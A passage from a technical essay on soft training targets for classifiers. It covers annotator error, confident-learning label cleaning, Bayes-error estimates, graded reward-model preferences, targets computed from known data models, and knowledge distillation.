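Singh and colleagues hold that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects true ambiguity, and that on such data the annotator distribution is the correct target because there is no single right answer. But some of the remaining entropy in the labels surely comes from carelessness. People misread instructions and click the wrong button, and a soft target then trains the classifier to reproduce their mistakes.

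Some disagreement seems to come from carelessness. At least a month after the first round, Weber-Genzel and colleagues showed their four annotators all the labels and explanations without names and asked whether each made sense. In 188 of the 500 pairs (38%), none of the annotators who had given a particular label still supported it. Anonymous crowd workers are unlikely to do better, since these annotators were mostly master's students in computational linguistics who were paid properly and spent about 26 hours on the first round. But the average number of different labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, and it would have fallen to 1 if carelessness explained all the disagreement.

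If annotators cast a share ε of the votes at random, the expected share for a class changes from p to (1 − ε)p + ε/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and 5% random votes, the correct class of a clear image gets 0.955 instead of 1, and a 60–40 split becomes 0.575 and 0.385. Random votes spread over all the classes, including implausible ones, whereas real ambiguity concentrates votes on one or two lookalikes. Mistakes between similar classes are harder to tell from ambiguity.

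Inputs with a known answer give a direct measure of carelessness. Nie and colleagues found items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators agreed. Newcomers had to get five of these right before starting, and about 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI work failed. The researchers then mixed such items into the real work at a rate of one in ten and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. Accuracy on these items levelled off at about 92%. An 8% error rate on clear items is enough to explain the seven dissenting votes on the headphones pair, which supports treating that pair as mislabelled, but it can't explain a 50–50 split.

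A popular but risky alternative is to remove annotators who often disagree with the rest. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the careless or dishonest annotators. The filters often removed honest dissenters instead. Most of the bad annotators answered much like everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. Someone who always gives the most common answer makes disagreement look smaller than it is, so carelessness can hide ambiguity as well as imitate it. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators by these methods. Both datasets collect opinions, on harmful language and on crowd work, so the filters may do less harm when annotators label photographs. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses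 annotators' backgrounds to separate systematic disagreement between groups from noise, but its main evidence comes from synthetic data.

### Why automatic cleaning flags ambiguous inputs

Fifty votes on every input is more than most projects can afford, so many teams let a trained model look for suspicious labels first. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed the best-known method, which works as follows:

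1. Predict class probabilities for each example with a model that did not train on that example, since a model that did may have memorised the label.
2. For each class j, compute a threshold t_j, the average predicted probability of j among the examples labelled j.
3. Count an example labelled i as a likely member of class j if its predicted probability of j is at least t_j. If several classes pass, the most probable one counts.
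4. Rescale the counts to match the number of examples with each label. The share in which i and j differ is the estimated error rate.
5. Flag that share of the dataset, starting with the examples whose label has the lowest predicted probability compared with the best alternative.

The method assumes that every example has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Ambiguous inputs violate both assumptions. Under the second, a blurred photo of a cat is as likely to be labeled "dog" as a sharp one.

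In the two-class task with the bell curves, every label records which curve produced the number, so no label is wrong. If a perfect model outputs the true probabilities, the threshold for each class is 0.775. About 5.3% of the examples labelled "first class" lie above x = 0.62, where the second class's probability exceeds its threshold, and about 65% lie below x = −0.62, where the first class's probability exceeds its threshold. Rescaling gives an estimated error rate of 5.3/(5.3 + 64.9), or 7.5%, although the true rate is zero. If 7.5% of the dataset is flagged, the flagged examples include every "first class" label above x = 0.44, where the first class still has a true probability of up to 29%.

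Deleting or relabelling those examples leaves only "second class" labels above 0.44. A classifier trained on the cleaned data would become almost certain at a point where the true probability is 0.71. Cleaning has the same effect here as majority voting with many voters, because a low predicted probability for the given label can result from either a wrong label or an ambiguous input.

When people check flagged labels, many turn out to be correct. Confident learning flagged 275 labels in the CIFAR-10 test set, and Northcutt and colleagues had five workers review each one. In 221 cases, at least three workers supported the original label. Of the other 54, only 18 had a majority for the proposed replacement, and 32 had no majority, which suggests that those images needed soft targets. Their examples of false flags include a badly drawn 5 and an indistinct shape that could be a potato. Over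 ten datasets, workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average.

Newer comparisons agree with this. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), confident learning flagged 0.3% of the clean labels in CIFAR-10 but 4.6% of those in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, many of them similar. Some of the flagged CIFAR-100 labels are probably wrong, since Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in nearly 6% of that dataset's test labels.

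Confident learning can also miss most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares it with a full human review of 40,000 scanned document pages. Reviewers judged 11.8% of the labels wrong or uncertain. Confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels.

Confident learning is useful for drawing up a list of inputs that deserve more votes. It shouldn't change labels by itself.

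### Estimating the Bayes error

Soft labels also show how much accuracy is left to gain. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, estimate the Bayes error of a two-class task by averaging the smaller class probability over a sample, where c_i is the true probability of one class at input i:

estimated Bayes error = (1/n) Σ min(c_i, 1 − c_i)

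| Input | c | min(c, 1 − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The average is 0.116, so no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 88.4% on such inputs. One with 14% error could improve by at most 2.4 percentage points, however long it trained. Input 3 accounts for two thirds of the total. For more than two classes, 1 minus the largest class probability replaces min(c, 1 − c).

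The estimate can be computed without a model or the inputs. With true probabilities it is correct on average, and 10,000 inputs put it within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error with 95% probability. Using vote shares instead makes it too low on average. At a true 60–40 split, the smaller vote share averages 0.30 with five votes and 0.395 with fifty, instead of 0.40, and with a single vote it is always 0. Ushio and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks quickly when most inputs are clear. For CIFAR-10H with the ten classes merged into animals and vehicles, they show a bias of at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with at most 56 under the bound from Ishida and colleagues.

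A larger problem is that the votes and the test labels may come from different tasks. Ishida and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's classes into two groups in four different ways. Each time, a Vision Transformer (a large image classifier) had a lower test error than the Bayes error they estimated from CIFAR-10H, although no classifier should be able to beat the Bayes error. The likely cause is that the CIFAR-10H workers saw only the shrunken pictures. When Ishida and colleagues drew the test labels from the CIFAR-10H votes instead, the network's error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it. The network therefore had almost no room to improve on the CIFAR-10H labels, but we can conclude little from this about how much it could improve on the original ones.

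Ushio and colleagues correct the estimate when the soft labels are distorted but still rank the inputs in the right order. They sort the inputs by soft label, fit a non-decreasing curve to one hard label per input (isotonic calibration), and apply the same average to the fitted values. Calibration without the correct ranking would not be enough, since a constant soft label of 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated but always gives an estimate of 50%.

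### "Slightly better" as a soft target

Ambiguity is also common when people compare two answers from an AI system. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into a probability that people prefer answer A:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is a two-class classifier whose logits are the scores. Its usual training label is one-hot, though annotators often give graded answers. Meta's Llama 3 team, for example, collected four levels of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

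Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use annotators' graded comparisons of two responses, A and B, as soft targets. The target is 1 if A is "better", 0.75 if "slightly better", 0.5 if "same", 0.25 if "slightly worse" and 0 if "worse", and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas with a target of 1 it keeps falling as the gap grows. The method assumes that the ratings average out to the share of the population that prefers A. To make this more plausible, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

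In Liu and colleagues' experiment, finer grades helped most on comparisons unlike the training data. A small Llama model chose the preferred answer in 76.7% of cases after training on one-hot labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. On data like the training set, all four versions scored between 93% and 94%. The graded labels came from a larger reward model rather than from people, and were generated in a way that guaranteed the paper's assumption held. The experiment therefore shows that graded labels help if the assumption holds, but not whether a person's "slightly better" corresponds to 0.75.

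Later work with real annotators is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (2025) used stated strength to rank comparisons rather than as a soft target, and its gain on a standard test was 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their judgments after three days, and they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" judgments were less consistent than the rest, so the researchers left them out of their tests.

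Other recent projects derive soft targets from disagreement between annotators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of annotators who prefer an answer as its target. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does the same, counting a tie as half a vote for each answer and "slightly better" as a full vote. If four people all find answer A slightly better, the target is 1, whereas the ordinal method gives 0.75. Image labels differ in the same way depending on whether annotators choose one class or state probabilities.

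Estimating vote shares reliably takes more votes per comparison than preference datasets usually have. MultiPref, one of the few that keep individual answers, has four annotators per comparison, two of them experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagree on half of the comparisons. If the true split is 60–40, a share estimated from four votes has a standard error of 0.24, about as large as the step from "same" to "slightly better".

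## Computing soft targets from a known model of the data

Estimating one class probability from votes can take dozens of annotators. If the process that generates the data is known, Bayes' rule gives the probability without annotators or sampling error. But an error in the assumed model can make the targets wrong, and collecting more data will not correct it.

### From densities to targets

The calculation takes four steps:

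1. Write down p(x | k), the density of inputs for each class k.
2. Choose the class frequencies π_k, the share of inputs that come from each class where people will use the classifier.
3. For each input, compute a score for every class, a_k = ln π_k + ln p(x | k).
4. Apply a softmax to the scores and use the result as the training target.

Step 4 is Bayes' rule, since exp(a_k) equals the class frequency times the density. The procedure uses logarithms because densities of large inputs are tiny. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, and with normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each pixel, its density is typically about 10⁻⁴⁸³. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that to zero, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. The corresponding scores are around −1,100, and subtracting the largest score from all of them before exponentiating avoids the division by zero without changing the softmax.

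In the two-class task, suppose the noise has standard deviation s instead of 1. The log-odds of the second class are

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2s²) = 2x/s²

At x = 0.2 this gives:

| Noise s | Log-odds at x = 0.2 | Target for the second class | Bayes error of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 30.9% |

A one-hot label of "second class" looks the same in all three rows.

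The class frequencies matter most for ambiguous inputs. If the second class supplies only 10% of inputs, the log-odds fall by 2.2 at every x. With s = 1, this lowers the target at x = 0.2 from 0.60 to 0.14, but at x = 3 only from 0.998 to 0.98. People often balance the classes in a training set, and a classifier trained on one-hot labels then learns probabilities that assume balanced classes. Computed targets avoid this because the frequencies enter only through the formula, so the training set can contain any mixture of inputs.

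### Known images in noise

The same calculation works for images if each class has a known picture t_k, its template, and the camera adds independent normal noise of standard deviation s to every pixel. Leaving out terms that are the same for all classes, the score is

a_k = ln π_k − ‖x − t_k‖²/(2s²)

so the template closest to the image gets the highest probability, and the noise decides by how much.

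Suppose each image is a template of a 1 or a 7, with equal probability, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in each pixel. The templates differ only in a bar of 16 pixels, which have brightness 0 in the 1 and 0.5 in the 7, so the other pixels don't affect the odds. If the bar in a noisy image has average brightness b, the log-odds of a 7 are 8(b − 0.25)/s². When b = 0.3 and s = 1, the log-odds are 0.4, so the soft target is 0.60 for "7" and 0.40 for "1".

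For two equally common classes, the Bayes error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d/(2s), where d is the distance between the templates and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The two digit templates are 2 apart, as are the means of the two bell curves, so with s = 1 the Bayes error is again 15.9%.

Real digits vary in position, slant and thickness, so each class needs many templates. The density of a class is the weighted sum of the densities around those templates. It is possible to list the templates for printed serial numbers, but not for photographs of cats.

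### Where such a model exists

The template formula applies most directly to digital radio, where the transmitter can send only a few known signals and the receiver can measure the strength of the noise. In detectors that count photons, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. If one source produces 4 counts on average and an equally common source produces 8, a reading of 6 has log-odds of 6 ln 2 − 4 = 0.16 for the brighter source, so the target for that source is 0.54.

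*SoftCVI* (Ward, Beaumont and Fasiolo, 2024) computes such targets in Bayesian statistics. The goal is to approximate a distribution over a model's unknown parameters when its density can be calculated only up to an unknown constant factor. The method draws several candidate parameter values and trains a classifier to identify the one that came from the true distribution. No candidate is known to have come from it, so there is no one-hot label, but a softmax over the logarithms of density ratios gives the exact target. The unknown constant adds the same number to every log ratio, so it cancels in the softmax. It would not cancel in ordinary classification if each class's density had its own unknown constant.

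Many simulators can generate inputs but can't evaluate a density. If such a simulator can redraw a random label for a fixed input, averaging the draws still gives a soft target. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) applies this to a small classifier that predicts, before a language model answers a prompt, whether the answer will be wrong. The model's answers vary between runs, so the target is the share of wrong answers among N samples. The paper proves that the loss on these shares is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the true probabilities. With m prompts, the sampling term in its error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mN). Ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts therefore reduce this term as much as one answer to each of 10,000, but they don't make up for a narrow range of prompts.

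People who can compute exact class probabilities usually train a classifier for speed, since the exact formula may require evaluating hundreds of densities per input. They may also do it for research, because known probabilities let them measure exactly what a training method gets wrong.

### What exact targets gain in simulations

De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, drew points from two classes in the plane, each an isotropic Gaussian with variance 1, centred at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). When the classes are equally common, the Bayes error is 24%, so much of the data is ambiguous. They estimated the centre of the first class from one-hot labels by averaging the points in that class, and from soft labels by averaging all the points, weighting each by its probability of belonging to the class. They repeated this 100,000 times for each setting, with 4 to 10,000 points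 and 1% to 50% of them from the first class.

The soft-label estimate was closer to the true centre at every sample size. The difference was largest for small samples and grew when the class was rare. The reason shows up in the expected squared errors, which for a large number of points n are approximately

one-hot labels: E₁[‖x − μ₁‖²] / (n·π₁)

exact probabilities: E₁[p(1 | x)·‖x − μ₁‖²] / (n·π₁)

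Here μ₁ is the true centre and E₁ is the average over inputs from the first class. The second formula multiplies every squared deviation by a probability below 1, so its value is always smaller than the first's. In this task it is about 36% smaller when the classes are equally common and about 90% smaller when the first class supplies 1% of the data. A rare class has few points of its own, and with soft labels the estimate of its centre also uses the other class's points in the region of overlap.

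This shows how much information soft labels carry, but it is not a practical way to estimate a centre, because computing the exact probabilities requires already knowing it. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) runs a more realistic test. It generates 100,000 points from three overlapping bell curves, computes the true probabilities with Bayes' rule, and trains networks on several kinds of target, including one-hot labels, smoothed labels and the outputs of a teacher. Test accuracy and calibration error correlated with the average distance between the targets and the true probabilities.

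### What happens when the targets are off

De Vries and Thierens repeated their simulation, adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each probability and clipping the result to between 0 and 1. They added no noise to the one-hot labels. The noisy soft labels still did better for small samples, but the one-hot labels matched them at about 50 points and did better beyond that, especially when the first class was rare.

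Many one-hot labels together convey what one soft label does, but that doesn't explain why the soft labels do worse. Clipping the noisy soft labels to between 0 and 1 is a more likely cause. When the true probability is close to 0, clipping removes the negative half of the noise, so the remaining noise averages about 0.04. If the first class supplies 1% of the points, its true probabilities over 100 points add up to about 1. Clipping adds more than 3 to that total, spread over points that nearly all come from the other class. This moves the estimated centre of the first class towards the other class, and more data doesn't correct it. Errors in soft targets are harmless if they average to zero for each input, but that is hard to achieve near 0 and 1 because probabilities are bounded.

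In their analysis of stochastic gradient descent, Morad and colleagues also find that training on soft targets converges less well as the estimated probabilities become noisier, until one-hot labels work just as well.

For more realistic data, de Vries and Thierens used 17 public tabular datasets, such as medical records and wine measurements. They trained a model on each dataset and treated its predictions as the ground truth. Then they hid some columns, sampled plausible values for them 1,000 times per row, and used the share of the model's predictions for each class as the soft label. The ambiguity comes from missing information, as in CIFAR-10's shrunken images. They compared methods that use the whole soft label with methods that keep only its most likely class. The best soft-label method, an ensemble, was significantly better with three of four types of classifier and about equal with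 the fourth.

They then distorted the soft labels in ways that psychologists have observed in people's probability estimates. The formula is

reported probability = p + (β/ε)·sin(επp)

With ε = 1, the reported values are too high if β is positive and too low if it is negative. With ε = 2, they are too close to 0.5 if β is positive and too extreme if it is negative. At the strongest setting, β = 0.3, a true value of 0.5 is reported as 0.8 with ε = 1, and a true value of 0.75 is reported as 0.60 with ε = 2.

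The soft-label ensembles kept the best AUC under all four distortions. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so it can be high even when the probabilities are wrong. De Vries and Thierens also measured the distance between predicted and true probabilities. By that measure, the soft-label ensembles stayed ahead on very ambiguous data, but the results were mixed on data with little ambiguity. Random noise hurt the soft-label methods more than the hard-label ones. When the noise was strong and the data had little ambiguity, the hard-label ensembles did as well or slightly better.

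In their last test, de Vries and Thierens used 717 urine cultures from a hospital. Medical experts had marked each one as an infection or not and rated their confidence from 5 to 10. Dividing that rating by 10 gave the soft label. Soft-label and hard-label methods predicted the experts' diagnoses about equally well, but the soft-label methods came much closer to the experts' confidence. That is an improvement if the experts' confidence was accurate, which can't be checked with this dataset.

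### A synthetic world of realistic images

Bell curves are a long way from photographs. A normalizing flow is a neural network that makes densities computable for images too. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, describe it as a simple base distribution plus a series of invertible transformations. If the function f turns an image x into a point of the base distribution, the density of the image is

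ln p(x) = ln p_base(f(x)) + ln |det J_f(x)|

The last term, the log-determinant of f's matrix of derivatives, accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. In the two-class task, the second class has a simple flow, f(x) = (x − 1)/s, which turns x into a standard normal variable, and the last term is −ln s.

In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one flow per class on AFHQ (about 15,000 photographs of the faces of cats, dogs and wild animals) and on ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They then froze the flows and used them to define a synthetic data distribution. Sampling from a class's flow gives a new labelled image, and computing that image's density under every class's flow gives its class probabilities by Bayes' rule.

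Known probabilities make it possible to measure the two parts of a classifier's cross-entropy separately. The average entropy of the true probabilities is the irreducible loss. It was 0.012 nats for the animal faces and 0.10 for ImageNet. The corresponding Bayes errors were 0.23% and 4.03%. The average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predictions is the reducible loss. On the animal faces, it changed with the number of training images as follows:

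| Training images | ResNet-18 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.117 |

On ordinary photographs, we can see only the total loss, so we can't tell whether a flat curve means that the classifier has learned everything or that it is stuck. Here the Vision Transformer is clearly stuck. Khorasani and colleagues also say that the reducible loss keeps shrinking after the total looks flat, because the irreducible loss dominates by then. That can't be the explanation for the animal faces, because the ResNet-18's reducible loss is twice the irreducible loss even at 40,000 images.

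The split also helps in choosing which images to label. On ImageNet, picking images with high reducible loss improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as picking those with the highest prediction entropy. Predictions can have high entropy because the image is ambiguous, in which case another label does little to improve the classifier.

### Exact probabilities against the most likely class

Khorasani and colleagues then compared two kinds of training target at five dataset sizes, from 100 to 5,000 images. One was the full vector of class probabilities, and the other was a one-hot label for the most likely class, which is what a majority vote would give with an unlimited number of voters. Training on the probabilities gave higher accuracy, by up to about 1 percentage point, at every size except 500 images, where the one-hot labels were slightly better. The networks trained on probabilities had an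 expected calibration error of 0.018, which the researchers call near-perfect.

This evidence is fairly weak. If the choice of target made no difference, training on the probabilities would still give the better result in at least four of five comparisons about 19% of the time. The paper doesn't report calibration error for the networks trained on one-hot labels, so we can't tell whether 0.018 is an improvement. An error of 0.018 is also unimpressive on such an easy task, since a network that classifies 97% of the images correctly and assigns probability 1 to every prediction has a calibration error of only 0.03.

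The experiment also used almost no ambiguous inputs. It must have used the animal faces, whose Bayes error is 0.23%, because its smallest training sets are far too small for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If all of that error came from images with a 60–40 split between two classes, they would make up 0.6% of the data, or about 29 of the 5,000 training images. Khorasani and colleagues' test of skewed training sets fits this, since class frequencies should matter little when nearly every image is clear. Changing the mix of the three classes from equal shares to 70%, 20% and 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.28 points.

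The targets for the animal faces are not exact class probabilities, because Khorasani and colleagues applied a "smoothing temperature" of 500, which presumably means that they divided the log densities by 500 before the softmax. Each image consists of 196,608 numbers, so if the log densities of two classes differ by just 0.01 nats per number, the log-odds are about 1,966 and the probability is practically 1. Dividing by 500 gives log-odds of 3.9 and a probability of 0.98. That is a more useful target, but the animals in the synthetic data are probably easier to tell apart than it implies. For ImageNet the temperature was 1, so those probabilities do follow from Bayes' rule.

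A better test would make the synthetic world more ambiguous. Theisen, Wang and colleagues had already found a way to do this in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021). They used a single flow for all classes, with a separate bell curve for each class in the base distribution. The stretching term is then the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule, so an image has the same class probabilities as its point in the base distribution. Widening the bell curves raises the Bayes error, just as raising s does in the two-class task, and can produce almost any Bayes error.

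Theisen and colleagues generated 60,000 training images at each of several settings, in the style of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. Networks trained on the ordinary labels came close to the Bayes error when the classes overlapped little, but the gap widened as the overlap grew. Exact probabilities should help most when the overlap is large, but neither study trained on them in that case.

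### When the formula is wrong

Suppose someone computes targets for the two-class task with s = 1 when the noise really has s = 2:

| x | Computed target (s = 1) | True probability (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.82 |

A classifier that learns these targets perfectly has an average loss of 0.93 nats on new labels. The true probabilities give 0.58, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.69, so by this measure the classifier is worse than one that ignores its input. It is still right 69% of the time, the same as a classifier that knows the true probabilities, because the more likely class is the same under the targets and the true probabilities in every row. But its average confidence is 88%. One-hot labels drawn from the real process would eventually correct the error, since 62% of the inputs at x = 1 belong to the second class,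 whereas computed targets repeat the error for every input.

With images, a small mistake in the noise model can have a large effect because the scores add up over pixels. The template formula assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent. If the camera's software spreads each noise value over a block of four pixels, and the templates differ by the same amount throughout each block, the formula counts the same evidence four times and the log-odds are four times too large. A true probability of 0.73 then becomes a target of 0.98. This kind of overcounting may partly explain why the animal-face probabilities needed such a high temperature.

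To test a formula, collect real inputs with real labels that played no part in choosing it, and compare two averages:

held-out loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(y_i | x_i)

average entropy = (1/n) Σ H(p(y | x_i))

If the formula is right, the held-out loss equals the entropy apart from sampling error, because the entropy is the expected loss when labels follow the formula's probabilities. A loss above the entropy usually means that the targets are overconfident, and a loss below it usually means that they are too soft. In the example with the wrong s, the loss is 0.93 and the entropy is 0.26, a gap that a hundred labels are enough to detect.

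The next step is to find the temperature that gives the lowest held-out loss. If the formula is correct, that temperature is 1. In both examples above, it is 4, and dividing the log-odds by 4 corrects the targets. No temperature will correct a formula that lacks a template or has one in the wrong place. It is therefore worth repeating the comparison on only the inputs that the formula treats as ambiguous, since a large majority of clear inputs can hide an error there.

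These tests need only one label per input, but it must be a single observation or one person's answer. Majority votes choose the more likely class more often than single labels do, so they make the targets from a correct formula look too soft.

Published error rates offer a cruder check. If a real classifier's error rate is clearly below the formula's Bayes error, the formula is wrong. Theisen and colleagues estimated Bayes errors for eleven image datasets from their flows, and for six of them the best published error rate was lower than the estimate. Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance or a slight misfit, but for CIFAR-10 the flow implied a Bayes error of 2.46%, while the best network had an error of 0.3%. Theisen and colleagues note that the flow fitted new CIFAR-10 images badly, and they suspect that it had too few training images. Soft targets from that flow would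 have trained a classifier to be uncertain about many clear images.

All of these checks need real inputs. A fully synthetic dataset passes them automatically because its labels and targets come from the same formula. People looking at its images may still disagree with those targets, as they do with some generated digits.

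## Taking soft targets from a teacher network

When nobody has a formula for the data, a trained teacher network can estimate the class probabilities. Training a student network on these estimates is called knowledge distillation, and it costs far less than hiring fifty annotators per input. The method only helps with ambiguous inputs if the teacher's probabilities contain information that the one-hot labels lack, and a teacher that has memorised its labels mostly reproduces them.

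### The distillation loss

Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained a small model to imitate a large one in 2006. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its present form and name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), with the aim of producing small, fast networks. On MNIST, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained on ordinary labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs.

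Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, give the usual loss as

loss = (1 − λ) · CE(y, q) + λ · T² · KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

Here CE is cross-entropy, y is the one-hot label, q holds the student's probabilities, and p_T and q_T are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. The mixing weight λ runs from 0 (labels only) to 1 (teacher only). The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the gradient of the second term by roughly the same factor.

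At T = 1, the two terms of the loss combine into cross-entropy with one soft target, (1 − λ)y + λp, because cross-entropy is linear in its target. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture labelled "cat" to which a teacher assigns probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. With λ = 0.5, the student's target is (0.86, 0.10, 0.03, 0.01). The paper also describes a Bayesian version of the loss in which the teacher's output acts as prior information. In effect, the teacher adds λ/(1 − λ) imaginary labels to the real one, which is one label when λ = 0.5 and nine when λ = 0.9.

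Zheng and Yang point out that applying a temperature is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so it can be done without the logits:

| Teacher's temperature | Cat | Fox | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Hinton and his co-authors used high temperatures to raise very small probabilities. For example, a teacher might give a handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. The ratio shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but at a temperature of 1 both probabilities are too small to affect the loss much. At a temperature of 4, they become about 0.03 and 0.005.

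The student's calibration depends on whether the temperature is applied to its outputs as well as the teacher's during training. If both networks train at T = 2 and the student matches the teacher perfectly, its logits equal the teacher's up to a constant. When used at T = 1, it gives the cat a probability of 0.72, as the teacher did. If only the teacher runs at T = 2, the student learns to give 0.50. Zheng and Yang found that distillation at T = 4 on both sides left students with more peaked predictions than ordinary training did, and they recommend dropping the student's temperature. Results from Morad and colleagues support this, at least on accuracy. With ordinary teachers at T = 4, dropping the student's temperature improved accuracy in 9 of 12 teacher–student pairs, by up to 0.9 points, and lowered it by at most 0.2 points in the others.

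Neither choice guarantees good probabilities. A student that predicts 0.50 is underconfident if the teacher's 0.72 was right. The safest way to pick the teacher's temperature is to choose the value with the lowest loss on held-out labels, as in the test for computed targets.

### How one-hot labels can teach ambiguity

A teacher trained on one-hot labels can produce useful soft targets because the labels of similar inputs together carry information about ambiguity, even though no single label does. In the two-class task, a model that can't treat each input near x = 0.2 separately learns to predict about 0.60 for all of them. An image classifier does something similar with blurred animals if its layers represent them alike and some are labeled "cat" and others "dog".

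A teacher that memorises its training labels gives the student no information about ambiguity at those inputs. For example, a teacher for the two-class task could output the true probability everywhere except at its own training inputs, where it repeats the label. It would be as accurate as possible and perfectly calibrated on new data, because a new input almost never coincides with an old one. But a student trained on the same inputs as the teacher would receive the original one-hot labels as targets. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in the worst case, a flexible enough teacher keeps the student's error above a fixed level however much data there is, even if the teacher generalises well.

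Something close to this probably happened in Morad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments. When students trained only on the outputs of ordinary teachers at temperature 1, their accuracy was between 0.1 points below and 0.5 points above that of students without a teacher. At temperature 4, the same teachers improved their students' accuracy by 1.7 to 3.9 points. The teachers' outputs on their own training images must have been nearly one-hot, with the useful information in the very small probabilities.

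In language models, memorising seems to affect the upper layers most. *Self-Knowledge Distillation for Learning Ambiguity* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier finding about texts that express both fear and anger but are labelled only "fear". The lower layers represent these texts close to texts labelled with both emotions, but the higher layers do not. The method therefore uses a lower layer as the teacher for the top one. It attaches a small classifier to every layer, measures the average entropy of each classifier's predictions, and picks the layer just before the largest drop in entropy. On an emotion dataset, this drop fell between the eighth and ninth layers after one epoch and stayed there. The top classifier trains on a weighted sum of the label (0.6) and the teacher layer's probabilities (0.4).

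They report matching ChaosNLI's distributions of human answers better than other methods trained on single labels. In a later, cruder step, they pick out the 10% of training examples that look most ambiguous and train for one more epoch on targets that average the one-hot label with a uniform distribution. With three classes, every such target gives about 0.67 to the labeled class and 0.17 to each of the others. For the example of the person gliding with a parachute, the target would give contradiction a 17% chance, even though annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral.

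### Getting better probabilities out of a teacher

The most direct protection against memorising is never to ask a teacher about an input it trained on. Dao and colleagues borrow a technique called cross-fitting from statistics:

1. Split the dataset into equal parts, for example ten.
2. For each part, train a teacher on all the other parts and use it to predict class probabilities for the part it has not seen.
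3. Train one student on the whole dataset with these held-out predictions as targets.

Confident learning uses held-out predictions for the same reason. Ten-fold cross-fitting requires training ten teachers, each on 90% of the data. Dao and colleagues tested cross-fitting with random forests on a credit-risk dataset, where a teacher of 500 trees overfitted, and it improved the student by up to 4 points of AUC. On CIFAR-10 they switched off data augmentation to make the teachers overfit, and distilled ResNets of 14 to 56 layers into one of 8 layers. Their methods raised the student's accuracy by up to 1.5 points over plain distillation. Cross-fitting helped most with the deepest teachers, and its benefit was clearest in the test loss, which fits the idea that overfitting damages the probabilities more than the choice of class.

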